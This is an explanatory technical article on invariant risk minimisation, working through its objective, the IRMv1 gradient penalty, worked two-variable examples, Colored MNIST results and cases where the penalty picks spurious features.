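# Invariant risk minimisation: why it works with few covariates and struggles with many

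## Prediction across environments, and what "dimension" counts

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a predictor on data from several sources so that it keeps working when conditions change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method because machine learning models often do well on data like their training data and badly on data from elsewhere. IRM has worked on some small problems and has often disappointed on larger ones. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz, one of the method's inventors, called the evidence that it beats ordinary training "limited". The number of input variables is one possible explanation for this record, but judging it requires a few ideas from statistics and clarity about which number "dimension" refers to.

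### Environments and risk

A predictor takes input variables, called covariates, and guesses an outcome. A hospital might predict pneumonia (the outcome) from age, temperature and blood results (the covariates). The number of covariates is d. A loss function measures how wrong each guess is, for example by its squared error, and a predictor's risk is its average loss over a population. Ordinary training pools all the training examples and looks for the predictor with the lowest average loss on them. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), "empirical" because the average is over the available data rather than the whole population.

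ERM makes sense if future examples come from the same distribution as past ones. Often they don't. An environment is a dataset from one set of conditions, and E is the number of environments available for training. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of data from ten countries, or of an economic series cut into blocks of time. The predictor may later have to work in every other country, or in an economy unlike any on record. The quantity of interest is therefore the out-of-distribution risk, the worst risk over all the environments that could occur:

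R_OOD(f) = max R_e(f), with the maximum over every possible environment e, seen or unseen.

Out-of-distribution risk is the maximum risk across all environments, so a predictor that does very well in ninety-nine countries and very badly in one has a very high out-of-distribution risk. We can't compute this risk because we have no data from most of the environments. A method has to use the E environments it has data from to identify which relationships will hold in the others.

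Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with photographs of cows, mostly on green pasture, and camels, mostly on sand. A network can reach a low training error by using green to identify cows, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose pasture lies behind 80% of the cows in one country's photographs and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength varies. Pooling the photographs hides this variation, which suggests that the link may not hold elsewhere.

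### Causes, effects and what stays stable

A feature is anything one can compute from the covariates, such as a single covariate, a weighted sum of several, or the colour of an image's background. An invariant feature has the same relationship with the outcome in every environment, while a spurious feature has a relationship that changes, whether or not the feature causes the outcome. There are d_c invariant features and d_e spurious ones. Some researchers use "spurious" for anything that correlates with the outcome without causing it, so *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) uses "environmental feature" instead.

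Causation matters because the relationship between an outcome and its direct causes tends to be invariant. Suppose a mechanism produces the outcome from its direct causes plus random noise. If a change of environment leaves that mechanism alone, the distribution of the outcome for given values of the causes stays the same, however much the causes themselves shift. Bühlmann traces this point to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and calls the proof trivial. The same invariance is not guaranteed when predicting an outcome from one of its effects, because the best prediction rule then depends on how much the outcome varies, which can differ between environments even when the mechanism does not.

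A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues puts numbers on this. Draw X1 with variance σ². Set Y to X1 plus noise, also of variance σ². Set X2 to Y plus noise of variance 1. So X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is an effect. Now take two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20, and fit Y by least squares:

- From X1 alone, the coefficient is 1 in both environments.
- From X2 alone, it is 0.952 in one and 0.976 in the other.
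- From both together, the weights on X1 and X2 are 0.09 and 0.91 where σ² = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 where σ² = 20.

In the training data where σ² = 10, using both covariates reduces the mean squared error from 10, with X1 alone, to about 0.9. ERM therefore puts most of its weight on X2. If something fixed X2 at a million in a new environment, the ERM predictor would be wrong by nearly a million, while the predictor that uses X1 alone would do no worse than before.

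Invariant predictors are not always causes. An effect of the outcome can be stable if nothing disturbs it. In the model that Rosenfeld and colleagues study, the label generates the invariant features, though they note that one could equally read the arrow the other way. A covariate can also stand in for a cause. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example with four covariates and three environments. X1 and X3 cause the outcome, X2 causes X3, and X4 is an effect of the outcome. One environment disturbs X1, another disturbs X2, and the third disturbs nothing. Because no environment disturbs the link from X2 to X3, the pair {X1, X2} predicts with the same coefficients and the same error everywhere, just as the true causes {X1, X3} do. X4 is unstable on its own, but adding it to either pair preserves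 the stability. Six of the sixteen possible subsets are invariant, and only one of them is the set of causes.

Richer environments would reveal which covariates only appear to be causes. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) makes the general point that the direct causes always form an invariant set, provided no environment interferes with the outcome's own mechanism. They are the unique smallest invariant set if the environments also meet further conditions. The four-covariate case violates those conditions, since {X1, X2} and {X1, X3} are both invariant and the same size.

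### Testing every subset

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned these ideas into a procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP). ICP assumes a linear model in which some subset of the covariates predicts the outcome with the same coefficients and noise distribution in every environment. For each subset of covariates, it regresses the outcome on that subset and tests whether the regressions agree across environments. It keeps every subset that the test fails to reject, then takes their intersection, the covariates that appear in all of them.

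If the test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset at most 5% of the time, then the set of true causes passes with probability at least 95%. Whenever it passes, the intersection of all passing subsets lies inside it and so contains no false cause. This guarantee holds however many other subsets are tested.

The tradeoff is that ICP can miss causes. In the four-covariate case above, the six invariant subsets have only X1 in common, so even with unlimited data ICP would return X1 and omit X3. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (Nguyen and Sabuncu, 2024) gives a case where {X1}, {X2} and {X1, X2} all pass the invariance test, so their intersection is empty and ICP returns no variables.

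The exhaustive search is also slow, because d covariates have 2^d subsets, which is 1,024 for d = 10 and 1,073,741,824 for d = 30. Nguyen and Sabuncu timed a Python version on a single processor core with 1,000 samples. It took about 3 seconds with 12 covariates, 30 seconds with 15, and just under half an hour with 21. Going from 18 to 21 covariates multiplied the time by eight, which is a doubling per covariate. At that rate, 30 covariates would take between ten and eleven days, and 40 would take about thirty years. In *sHAIL-Causal* (2026), the running time also roughly doubled with each added variable, and in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024), the exhaustive search ran past a 30-minute limit at 20 covariates.

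Peters and colleagues suggested ways to test fewer subsets. One is to assume that the outcome has few direct causes. If it has at most three, 30 covariates leave 4,526 subsets to test instead of about a billion. Another is to screen the covariates first with a method such as the Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, but this weakens the guarantee. Nguyen and Sabuncu had to do similar screening to run ICP on 6,170 yeast genes, cutting the candidates for each target gene to ten. Newer search methods, including theirs and that of Zhang and colleagues, avoid testing every subset.

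Arjovsky and colleagues proposed IRM partly because the computation ICP needs grows exponentially with the number of covariates, and partly because ICP presupposes "a meaningful causal graph relating the observed variables". That assumption is reasonable for genes or blood results but odd for pixels. No fixed subset of pixels contains a cow's shape, because cows appear in different parts of the frame. Instead of choosing a subset, IRM learns a representation Φ, a function of all the covariates, on which the same final predictor is optimal in every environment.

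They also objected that ICP requires the noise in Y to be equal across environments. In the two-variable example, the noise differs between the two environments, so with enough data ICP rejects even the correct subset, {X1}. Their objection that ICP handled only linear models was weaker, since Bühlmann had already pointed readers to software for a non-linear version. IRM avoids the search over subsets, but Zhang and colleagues note that it does not in general guarantee recovery of the true causes, even in linear problems.

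### Several numbers under one name

ICP becomes impractical with many covariates because it may have to test all 2^d subsets of them. IRM never lists the subsets, so if it also struggles on large problems, there must be another reason, and "high-dimensional" is too vague to identify it. Image problems tend to combine many pixels, a large network, probably many spurious features, and only a handful of environments. When all of these change at once, a drop in performance can't be traced to any one of them.

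A large number of inputs, d, makes statistical estimation harder when the sample size n is small. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* describes this as the general obstacle to discovering causes from observational data. The obstacle can appear even when d is modest. In *sHAIL-Causal*, with nine variables and 600 samples per environment, even the exhaustive search did not reliably find the right set. But d does not measure how many relationships are unstable. For example, a hospital could add a hundred columns of irrelevant measurements to its records without adding any spurious features.

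The number of spurious features, d_e, counts unstable properties of the data, however many inputs carry them. If the background of grass or sand were the only spurious feature in the cow photographs, d_e would be 1, even with several hundred thousand pixels per image. A hospital table with 30 columns might have 20 whose link with the diagnosis depends on local habits of testing and record-keeping. d_e should be compared with the number of environments, E, because each environment rules out only some of the ways a predictor could exploit unstable features. In the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the success of IRM depends on whether E exceeds d_e. They assume unlimited data within each environment, so more data from the same environments would not help. For complex data, they expect E to be smaller than d_c, and d_c to be far smaller than d_e, so E would probably be too small for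 IRM to succeed.

"Dimension" could also, less obviously, mean the rank of the representation, r. When Φ is linear, it is a matrix, and its rank is the number of independent directions in the data that it retains. A representation that keeps X1 and discards X2 has rank 1. A higher dimension in this sense makes the requirement on environments easier to meet, because for a fixed number of inputs, the linear theorem that Arjovsky and colleagues prove requires *fewer* environments as the rank rises.

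The number of model parameters is a separate count, which can change while d, d_e and E stay the same. A linear model on a 30-column table has 31 parameters. A neural network on the same table, with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, has 32,001. With 5,000 patients the network is overparameterised, meaning that it has more parameters than examples and can fit the training data exactly. Many different predictors then reach zero training error, and the training procedure determines which one is selected, usually one with small weights. Arjovsky and colleagues construct a case with n examples and 2n inputs in which predicting from the causes requires very large weights and predicting from the effects requires tiny ones, so a preference for small weights selects the effects. They hoped that a search for invariance would help in such cases.

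Whether any of these numbers is large depends on whether it is compared with E or n, and increasing one does not make up for a shortage of the other. Lopez-Paz calls the IRM problem "doubly underspecified" because training covers only some of the environments, and only finitely many examples from each. Adding ten million photographs from the same two countries leaves E at 2, while taking twenty photographs from each of fifty countries gives a large E but a poor estimate of the risk in each country. Even the two-variable example can have too few examples. The coefficient on X2 alone differs between the two environments by only 0.023, and with a hundred examples in each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.026, so the difference can't be distinguished from chance.

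## The IRM objective and the penalty used in practice

The goal of IRM is to find a representation Φ on which a single final predictor, w, is optimal in every environment. The full predictor, w∘Φ, applies Φ and then w. Arjovsky and colleagues call it an invariant predictor when w meets that condition. In a neural network, w could be the last layer and Φ everything before it.

### The two-level problem

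Useless predictors can meet this definition too, so IRM looks for the most accurate one that does:

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, summing over the E training environments,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other final predictor on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

The first line is ordinary risk minimisation. The second is a constraint we can check by freezing Φ and retraining only the final predictor on each hospital's data separately. If any retrained predictor beats w on its own hospital's data, the pair (Φ, w) violates this constraint.

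For squared error and for cross-entropy (the usual loss in classification), the best final predictor is a conditional expectation, the average outcome among examples with the same features. The constraint therefore requires that

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment,

for every feature value h that occurs in all of them. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and grass lies behind 80% of cows and 20% of camels in one country, and behind 90% and 10% in the other. If Φ reports only whether there is grass, the share of cows among the grassy photographs is 80% in the first country and 90% in the second, so this Φ fails.

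The constraint allows both the distribution of the features and the noise to vary between environments. In the two-variable example, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, both the variance of X1 and the noise in Y double from one environment to the other, but the average of Y given X1 = x is x in both. A method that forces the features to have matching distributions would wrongly reject X1 because its variance changes.

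Minimising the worst training risk instead of the average would not be enough either. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the training risks. In the example, minimising any such average gives X2 a weight between 0.91 and 0.95.

The IRM objective is hard to optimise because each constraint contains its own minimisation, so every change to Φ means solving E inner problems again. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) keeps the constraint but searches for a solution differently. It gives each environment its own final predictor, uses the average of these for all predictions, and updates them in turn, each to lower the risk in its own environment. For a broad class of final predictors, including non-linear ones, the average is an invariant predictor once changing any one of them no longer lowers the risk in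 its environment. Most other work uses IRMv1, a simpler approximation that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed. *RMBRec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, calls it the most widely adopted implementation of IRM.

### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

IRMv1 replaces the constraint that w be optimal in every environment with a penalty. It adds a term λ·D to each environment's risk, where D measures how far w is from optimal in that environment and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The next step is to choose a D that is smooth enough to minimise numerically.

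With squared error and a linear w, the obvious penalty is the squared distance between w and the least-squares solution on Φ in each environment, but this distance is discontinuous at the correct representation. In the two-variable example, let the representation be (X1, c·X2), where c controls how much of the spurious feature gets through, and let w = (1, 0), which uses only X1. The correct value of c is 0. When c is tiny but not zero, least squares still uses X2 and compensates for the small c with a very large coefficient. The distance therefore grows without bound as c approaches zero, then drops to zero at c = 0. The table gives its values for σ² = 10, next to those of the penalty that Arjovsky and colleagues chose instead.

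| c | Squared distance from the least-squares solution | Squared violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An optimiser that reduces the value in the middle column moves away from the right answer, towards heavier use of X2. Arjovsky and colleagues found that even severe regularisation of the least-squares fits did not fix this.

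The trouble comes from a matrix inversion. The least-squares solution satisfies the normal equations,

E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ] w = E[Φ(X)Y],

and solving them for w means inverting the matrix on the left, which is nearly singular when c is small. The alternative is to leave the equations unsolved, plug in the current w, and penalise the squared difference between the two sides. This is the right-hand column of the table. It equals 100c², a smooth curve with its minimum at c = 0, and it is zero exactly when w is optimal.

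An optimiser could still shrink the new penalty to almost nothing without becoming any more invariant. For example, multiplying Φ by 0.01 and w by 100 leaves every prediction the same but reduces the penalty by a factor of 10,000. Since Φ can absorb any rescaling or other invertible change to w, one can prevent this by fixing w in advance and searching over Φ alone. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that w can even be a single number, 1.0. Φ then outputs the prediction itself, and w is just a dummy multiplier.

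With w reduced to one number, the violation of the normal equations is, up to a constant factor, the derivative of the risk with respect to w. Derivatives exist for other losses too, which gives the general form:

IRMv1: minimise over Φ the sum, over environments, of R_e(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)².

A derivative of zero means that a tiny rescaling of the predictions would not change the risk. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in w, no larger rescaling would lower the risk either. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) states that, under this condition, the derivative is zero exactly when no other multiplier does better in that environment. The derivative tests only multipliers, whereas the original constraint, if it allows non-linear final predictors, also tests whether a curved function of the predictions would do better.

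In the two-variable example, with equal amounts of data from both environments, ERM puts weights of 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on X2. Where σ² = 10, the derivative for this predictor is +0.59, so slightly smaller predictions would lower the error. Where σ² = 20, it is −0.59, so slightly larger predictions would lower the error. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM chooses this predictor. The penalty squares them before adding, so they don't cancel, and the total is 0.69. For X1 alone, both derivatives are zero, so the penalty is too.

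Whether that is enough depends on λ. The two risks sum to 1.9 for the ERM predictor and 30 for X1 alone, so λ must exceed about 41 for X1 alone to have the lower IRMv1 objective. Even then, the minimiser still uses X2, with a weight of about 0.23 at λ = 1,000 and about 0.026 at λ = 1,000,000. For linear w, the solutions approach those of the constrained problem only as λ grows without limit. A large λ can also reduce accuracy. In a text-classification task with actors' names as the spurious feature, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) found that raising λ from 10 to 100 cut reliance on the names by two-thirds but lowered accuracy in new environments from 74.5% to 70.4%.

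### What one training step computes

A training step takes a batch of examples from each environment. The model predicts an outcome for each example, and the program multiplies every prediction by the dummy number 1.0 and computes the losses. It averages the losses within each environment to estimate that environment's risk. It then differentiates this average with respect to the dummy number, which estimates how much rescaling the predictions would change the risk. It squares the derivative, multiplies it by λ, adds the risk, and sums the results over environments. It then differentiates the total with respect to the parameters of Φ and updates them, keeping the dummy number at 1.0.

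In the short example program that Arjovsky and colleagues published, the penalty is weighted 100,000 times as heavily as the error. The program never computes the inner minimisation of the original problem, so IRMv1 needs little enough computation to be used with neural networks. The number of covariates affects the amount of computation only through the size of the model.

A batch gives only a noisy estimate of the derivative, and squaring that estimate inflates the penalty on average. If the true derivative is g and the estimate is g plus random error, the squared estimate averages g² plus the variance of the error. For the predictor that uses X1 alone, the true derivative is zero in both environments, but with batches of 100 examples the squared estimates average 4 in one and 16 in the other, a total of 20. The total for the ERM predictor would average only 2.9. Squaring the estimates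 would therefore penalise the correct predictor about seven times as heavily as the wrong one.

Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by drawing two independent batches from the same environment and multiplying one estimate by the other. Because the two errors are independent, their product averages to zero, so the product of the estimates averages to g². In practice, one can split a single batch in half, as the documentation for Marr Lab's *Trainer IRM* software explains. The product of the estimates is still noisy and can be negative. For X1 alone, with each batch of 100 split into halves, the total has a standard deviation of about 33, compared with the true difference of 0.69 between the two predictors. Training has to average out this noise over many steps or use larger batches.

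### One equation per environment

The step from a vector w to a single number looks as if it should lose something. Theorem 4 of Arjovsky and colleagues gives the exact condition for linear models. A linear predictor is a vector v of d coefficients, one per covariate, and its prediction is v·x. The gradient ∇R_e(v) is another vector of length d, and it gives the rate at which the risk in environment e changes as each coefficient changes. Suppose each R_e is convex and differentiable. Then v is an invariant predictor, in the sense that some linear Φ and some w optimal on it in every environment together produce v, if and only if

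v · ∇R_e(v) = 0 for every environment e.

To prove this, let v = Φᵀw. If w is optimal on Φ in environment e, the derivative of the risk with respect to w is zero. By the chain rule, this derivative is Φ∇R_e(v), so v·∇R_e(v) = w·Φ∇R_e(v) = 0. Conversely, suppose v·∇R_e(v) = 0 in every environment. Let Φ compute the single feature v·x and let w = 1. The derivative of the risk with respect to w is then v·∇R_e(v), which is zero, and because the risk is convex, w = 1 is optimal.

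In the two-variable example, the predictor that uses X1 alone is v = (1, 0). Its gradients are (0, −20) in one environment and (0, −40) in the other. Neither is zero, so adding some X2 would lower the risk in both environments. But both gradients are perpendicular to v, so rescaling v would not lower it, and v is invariant by the theorem. Any Φ that produces v must discard the directions in which the gradients point, and here both point along X2.

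Each environment therefore supplies one scalar equation, however many covariates there are. Ordinary least squares requires the whole gradient to vanish, which gives d equations for d unknown coefficients and normally determines a unique answer. IRM's penalty is zero as long as the gradient in each environment has no component along v. Two environments therefore supply two equations, which is as many as there are unknowns when there are two covariates. With 30 covariates, those two equations would ordinarily leave a 28-dimensional family of predictors with zero penalty. Among these, the risk term favours whichever predicts best in the training environments.

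If Φ keeps r independent directions, then w has r components and its optimality imposes r equations per environment. The linear theorem mentioned earlier therefore needs fewer environments as the rank rises. IRMv1 checks only one equation per environment, whatever the intended rank of the representation.

The count is the same for neural networks. For any differentiable loss, *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) writes the condition for zero penalty as

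E_e[(∂loss/∂f) · f] = 0,

where f is the model's output. With squared error, ∂loss/∂f is twice the prediction error, so the condition is that the error times the prediction averages to zero. With the logistic loss for two classes, it is the predicted probability minus the actual label (1 or 0), and f is the score from which the model computes that probability. Either way there is one average per environment. The original constraint requires the average outcome to match across environments at every value of the features, which is a whole curve of conditions. A model can satisfy the single average with predictions that are too high in one range and too low in another, as long as these errors balance. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* also points out that the quantities in the average depend on how the scores are distributed in each environment, so a zero in two environments need not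 mean that anything is shared between them. Arjovsky and colleagues had anticipated part of this, and left it as an open question whether some non-invariant predictors would get past both the penalty and the risk term.

### The zero predictor and the shape of the problem

v = 0 is always a solution, because v·∇R_e(v) is then 0 whatever the gradient is, for any number of environments and covariates. The same is true of a neural network that outputs zero for every input, since rescaling zero leaves it unchanged.

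The zero predictor need not be invariant in the original sense. If the average outcome in some environment is not zero, a constant guess equal to that average would do better, but multiplying the zero predictor by a constant cannot produce that guess. Only the risk term in the objective rules out the zero predictor, and it easily prevents it from being the global minimum if there is a useful invariant feature. In the two-variable example, the risks sum to 60 for the zero predictor and 30 for X1 alone.

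But an optimiser may never reach the global minimum. Suppose X1 is the only covariate, so there is nothing spurious to remove and the right coefficient is 1. The penalty is then proportional to β²(1 − β)², where β is the coefficient, so it is zero at β = 0 and β = 1 and positive in between. At λ = 1 the full objective has two local minima, one at β = 1 and one at β = 0.015. Gradient descent that starts below about 0.48 converges to the wrong one, β = 0.015. The problem is therefore non-convex even with one covariate and a linear model, and the result depends on where training starts. Arjovsky and colleagues warn of this sensitivity to initialisation.

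The penalty has the same hump in classification. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) shows that, under the logistic loss, the gradient of IRMv1 for a single example equals the ordinary gradient times a coefficient that can become negative. When it does, the update makes the fit to that example worse. The formula implies that this can happen to correctly classified examples once λ exceeds about 3.8. The update then pulls a weak but correct score back towards zero, where the penalty vanishes. Training can therefore alternate between improving the fit to an example and undoing that improvement. In practice, the penalty applies to the average over an environment rather than to single examples, so the effect is less direct.

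In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) studied how the shape of the penalty affects what a model learns as λ rises. In their simplest model, the coefficient on a feature is the product of two trainable weights, as in a small two-layer network. When both weights are small, the penalty is of fourth order in them, whereas the benefit from using the feature is of second order. The penalty therefore can't stop a spurious feature's coefficient from starting to grow, though it can limit how large it becomes. When the weights are larger, higher-order terms of mixed sign dominate. Wang and colleagues predicted that reliance on a feature need not change steadily with λ, and could drop sharply when λ is large. In their experiments with linear and neural networks, IRM showed such non-monotonic paths, while several other invariance penalties gradually shrank the spurious feature's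 coefficient.

With two covariates one can draw the solutions. Under squared error, each environment's equation describes an ellipse in the plane of possible coefficients, or an ellipsoid when there are more covariates. For σ² = 10 the ellipse is

10v₁² + 20v₁v₂ + 21v₂² = 10v₁ + 20v₂.

This environment's ellipse passes through the zero predictor, X1 alone at (1, 0), X2 alone at (0, 0.952), and the environment's least-squares solution at (0.09, 0.91). All four have a penalty of exactly zero, so with data from this environment only, the risk term selects the least-squares solution. A second environment adds a second ellipse, which also passes through zero, and only the points where the two ellipses meet have zero penalty in both environments.

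## Why two environments can be enough when few features are spurious

With two covariates, two environments are enough if their ellipses intersect only at predictors that ignore the spurious feature. In the example where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, one can find the intersections by hand.

### Solving the two-variable example

As before, X1 and the noise in Y both have variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The noise in X2 has variance 1. Subtracting X1 from X2 leaves the noise in Y plus the noise in X2, so the difference is an imperfect measurement of the noise in Y. Least squares predicts Y by adding a fraction σ²/(σ² + 1) of this difference to X1, so the weights are 1/(σ² + 1) on X1 and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X2. ERM on the pooled data uses the average σ², 15, which gives its weights of 1/16 and 15/16.

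Now take any linear predictor aX1 + bX2. Its penalty is zero in an environment when the prediction times its error averages to zero. Write N for the noise in Y and M for the noise in X2:

prediction = (a + b)X1 + bN + bM

error = (a + b − 1)X1 + (b − 1)N + bM

X1, N and M are independent and average zero, so only the products of matching terms survive the averaging:

σ²(a + b)(a + b − 1) + σ²b(b − 1) + b² = 0,

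which expands to

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

The bracket does not contain σ², so subtracting the equation for σ² = 10 from the one for σ² = 20 leaves ten times the bracket. The bracket must therefore be zero, and so must b². With b = 0 the bracket reduces to a² − a, so a is 0 or 1. Of these two solutions, (1, 0), the predictor that uses X1 alone, has the lower risk.

The argument works for any two different values of σ², and both solutions satisfy the equation for every other value. A predictor trained at σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 therefore has zero penalty at σ² = 1,000. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast this with minimising the worst training risk, which protects only against conditions between those seen in training.

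The two ellipses touch at the solutions without crossing, so the gap between them is very narrow near (1, 0). A predictor in that gap can use a little of X2 with little penalty, because the penalty grows only as the fourth power of b, while the training risk falls in proportion to b. Balancing the two, the remaining weight on X2 shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of λ when λ is large. This is why a thousandfold increase in λ cut that weight only about ninefold in the earlier calculation.

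### What has to differ between the environments

In this example, the variance of X1 and the noise in Y change together. Suppose instead that they can change separately, and call the three variances V1 (for X1), VY (for the noise in Y) and V2 (for the noise in X2). The condition for zero penalty becomes

V1(a + b)(a + b − 1) + VY·b(b − 1) + V2·b² = 0.

The first environment in the table has V1 = 10, VY = 10 and V2 = 1, and something doubles in the second.

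| What doubles in the second environment | Predictors (a, b) with zero penalty in both | The one with the lowest training risk |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of X1 and noise in Y | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Noise in X2 | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Variance of X1 only | (0, 0), (1, 0), (−0.91, 0.91), (0.09, 0.91) | (0.09, 0.91) |
| Noise in Y only | (0, 0), (1, 0), (−0.11, 1), (−0.89, 1) | (−0.11, 1) |

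IRM finds the right predictor in the first two rows and keeps X2 in the last two. When only the variance of X1 changes, the best way to combine X1 and X2 stays the same, so the ordinary least-squares predictor is invariant across the two environments. When only the noise in Y changes, one mixture of X1 and X2 is equally well calibrated in both. Both predictors rely heavily on X2, so they would fail if something later disturbed it. Even with one spurious feature, two environments are enough only if they differ in a way that reveals that the feature is spurious.

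The right kind of difference can expose many spurious features at once. Arjovsky and colleagues' example program has two copies of X1 and two of X2, and the outcome is the sum of the two copies of Y. With k copies, the same subtraction gives

b₁² + b₂² + … + b_k² = 0,

so every spurious coefficient must be zero, whether k is 2 or 2,000. The risk term then sets every coefficient on the causes to 1. Two environments suffice here because a single quantity, σ², drives all the changes. If the σ² of each copy changed by a different factor, the two equations would no longer force every b to zero.

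*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) shows a related result: two environments in addition to a baseline are enough to identify a causal graph if the causal mechanisms stay fixed while the environment shifts. This holds for any number of variables, as long as the system has no causal loops and the variables and noise terms determine each other one-to-one.

Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that two environments suffice whenever only the right representation can make the average outcomes match in both. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proved something close to this for the original IRM constraint, which compares all possible final predictors. The proof assumes that the covariates and outcome take finitely many values, and that the environments belong to a family whose probabilities vary smoothly (technically, analytically)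 with some parameters. Under these assumptions, almost any two distinct environments are enough to identify which predictors are invariant across the whole family.

A representation sorts the possible inputs into groups, and finitely many inputs can form only finitely many groups. If a group's average outcome varies at all across the family of environments, two environments will give the same average only by coincidence.

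The number of covariates doesn't appear in this theorem, but it assumes the averages are known exactly. Thirty yes-or-no covariates have over a billion possible combinations, and no realistic dataset is large enough to estimate the average outcome for every group of these combinations. The theorem also depends on its smoothness assumption. Kamath and colleagues construct a family that changes direction abruptly, and even infinitely many training environments from before the turn don't reveal what happens after it. For IRM with a linear final predictor, their proof needs infinitely many training environments.

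### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRM on a problem with many more inputs. MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and they made a coloured version of it as follows:

1. Label each image 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip the label with probability 25%.
3. Choose the colour, red or green, to match the label, but swap it with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

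The flipped labels mean that no model can get more than 75% right from the shape of the digit. Colour alone gives 80% in one training environment and 90% in the other, so a model that minimises training error will rely on it. In the test environment, the same rule is right only 10% of the time. The results, averaged over ten runs, were:

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
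| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

The greyscale model receives no colour information, so it shows what a network of this kind achieves when someone removes the spurious feature by hand. IRM came within about six percentage points of its accuracy, even though the training data did not specify which feature to ignore. IRM did not become fully invariant, because the share of images labelled 1 still differed between environments for the most extreme scores. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples with those scores. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) followed IRM during training on Colored MNIST and found that test accuracy rose while a measure of how much the learned features differed between environments fell, which suggests that the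 network was discarding colour.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards IRM because, according to Kamath and colleagues, the IRM settings were chosen for the best worst-case accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment, while the ERM settings were arbitrary. Better settings would be unlikely to help ERM much, though, because colour is the better predictor in both training environments.

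Colored MNIST has many inputs but only one spurious feature. Each image has 14 × 14 pixels in two colour channels, so d = 392. Every image is either red or green, so colour is a single binary feature and d_e = 1. There are two training environments, so E = 2. Both d_e and E are the same as in the two-variable example. IRM's success here is good evidence that it can work with a few hundred inputs, but Colored MNIST doesn't test it on problems with many spurious features.

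Kamath and colleagues make the similarity explicit by reducing the task to two covariates, X1 for the digit and X2 for the colour, each of which is +1 or −1. X1 differs from the label with probability 0.25, and X2 differs from it with probability 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the training environment. Given unlimited data, IRM with a linear final predictor finds the right answer, 0.5·X1. Its loss in the test environment (half the squared error) is 0.375, compared with 0.985 for ERM and 0.5 for always predicting zero.

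### Failures with two covariates

The 25% label noise matters. Kamath and colleagues kept the two-covariate problem but reduced the noise in X1 to 10%, and let X2 differ from the label with probability 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. IRMv1 gets this version wrong, even though it looks easier because the digit is now the more reliable signal in both environments.

Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied the algebra that explains why. Let r be the correlation between X1 and the label, which is 0.8 in both environments, and let c be the correlation between X2 and the label, which is 0.6 in one and 0.5 in the other. For the predictor aX1 + bX2, the penalty is zero when

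a² + b² + 2abrc = ar + bc.

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 2abr = b. This holds if b = 0, which gives the zero predictor and the correct one, 0.8·X1. It also holds if a = 1/(2r) = 0.625, and substituting that back gives b = ±0.33. At this value of a, changing c changes both sides of each environment's equation by the same amount, so the penalty stays at zero however reliable the colour is.

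| Predictor | Weights on X1 and X2 | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss when colour is wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Original IRM | 0.80, 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.625, 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Minimising the risk term selects the wrong predictor because that predictor has the lowest training loss of those with zero penalty. As λ increases, IRMv1 moves smoothly from the ERM solution towards this predictor, so its reliance on colour grows from 0.25 to 0.33. A stronger invariance penalty therefore makes the model less robust than ERM. The penalty harms the model's confidence but not its accuracy, because all the predictors except the zero predictor classify every example by the sign of X1 and are right 90% of the time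 in every environment.

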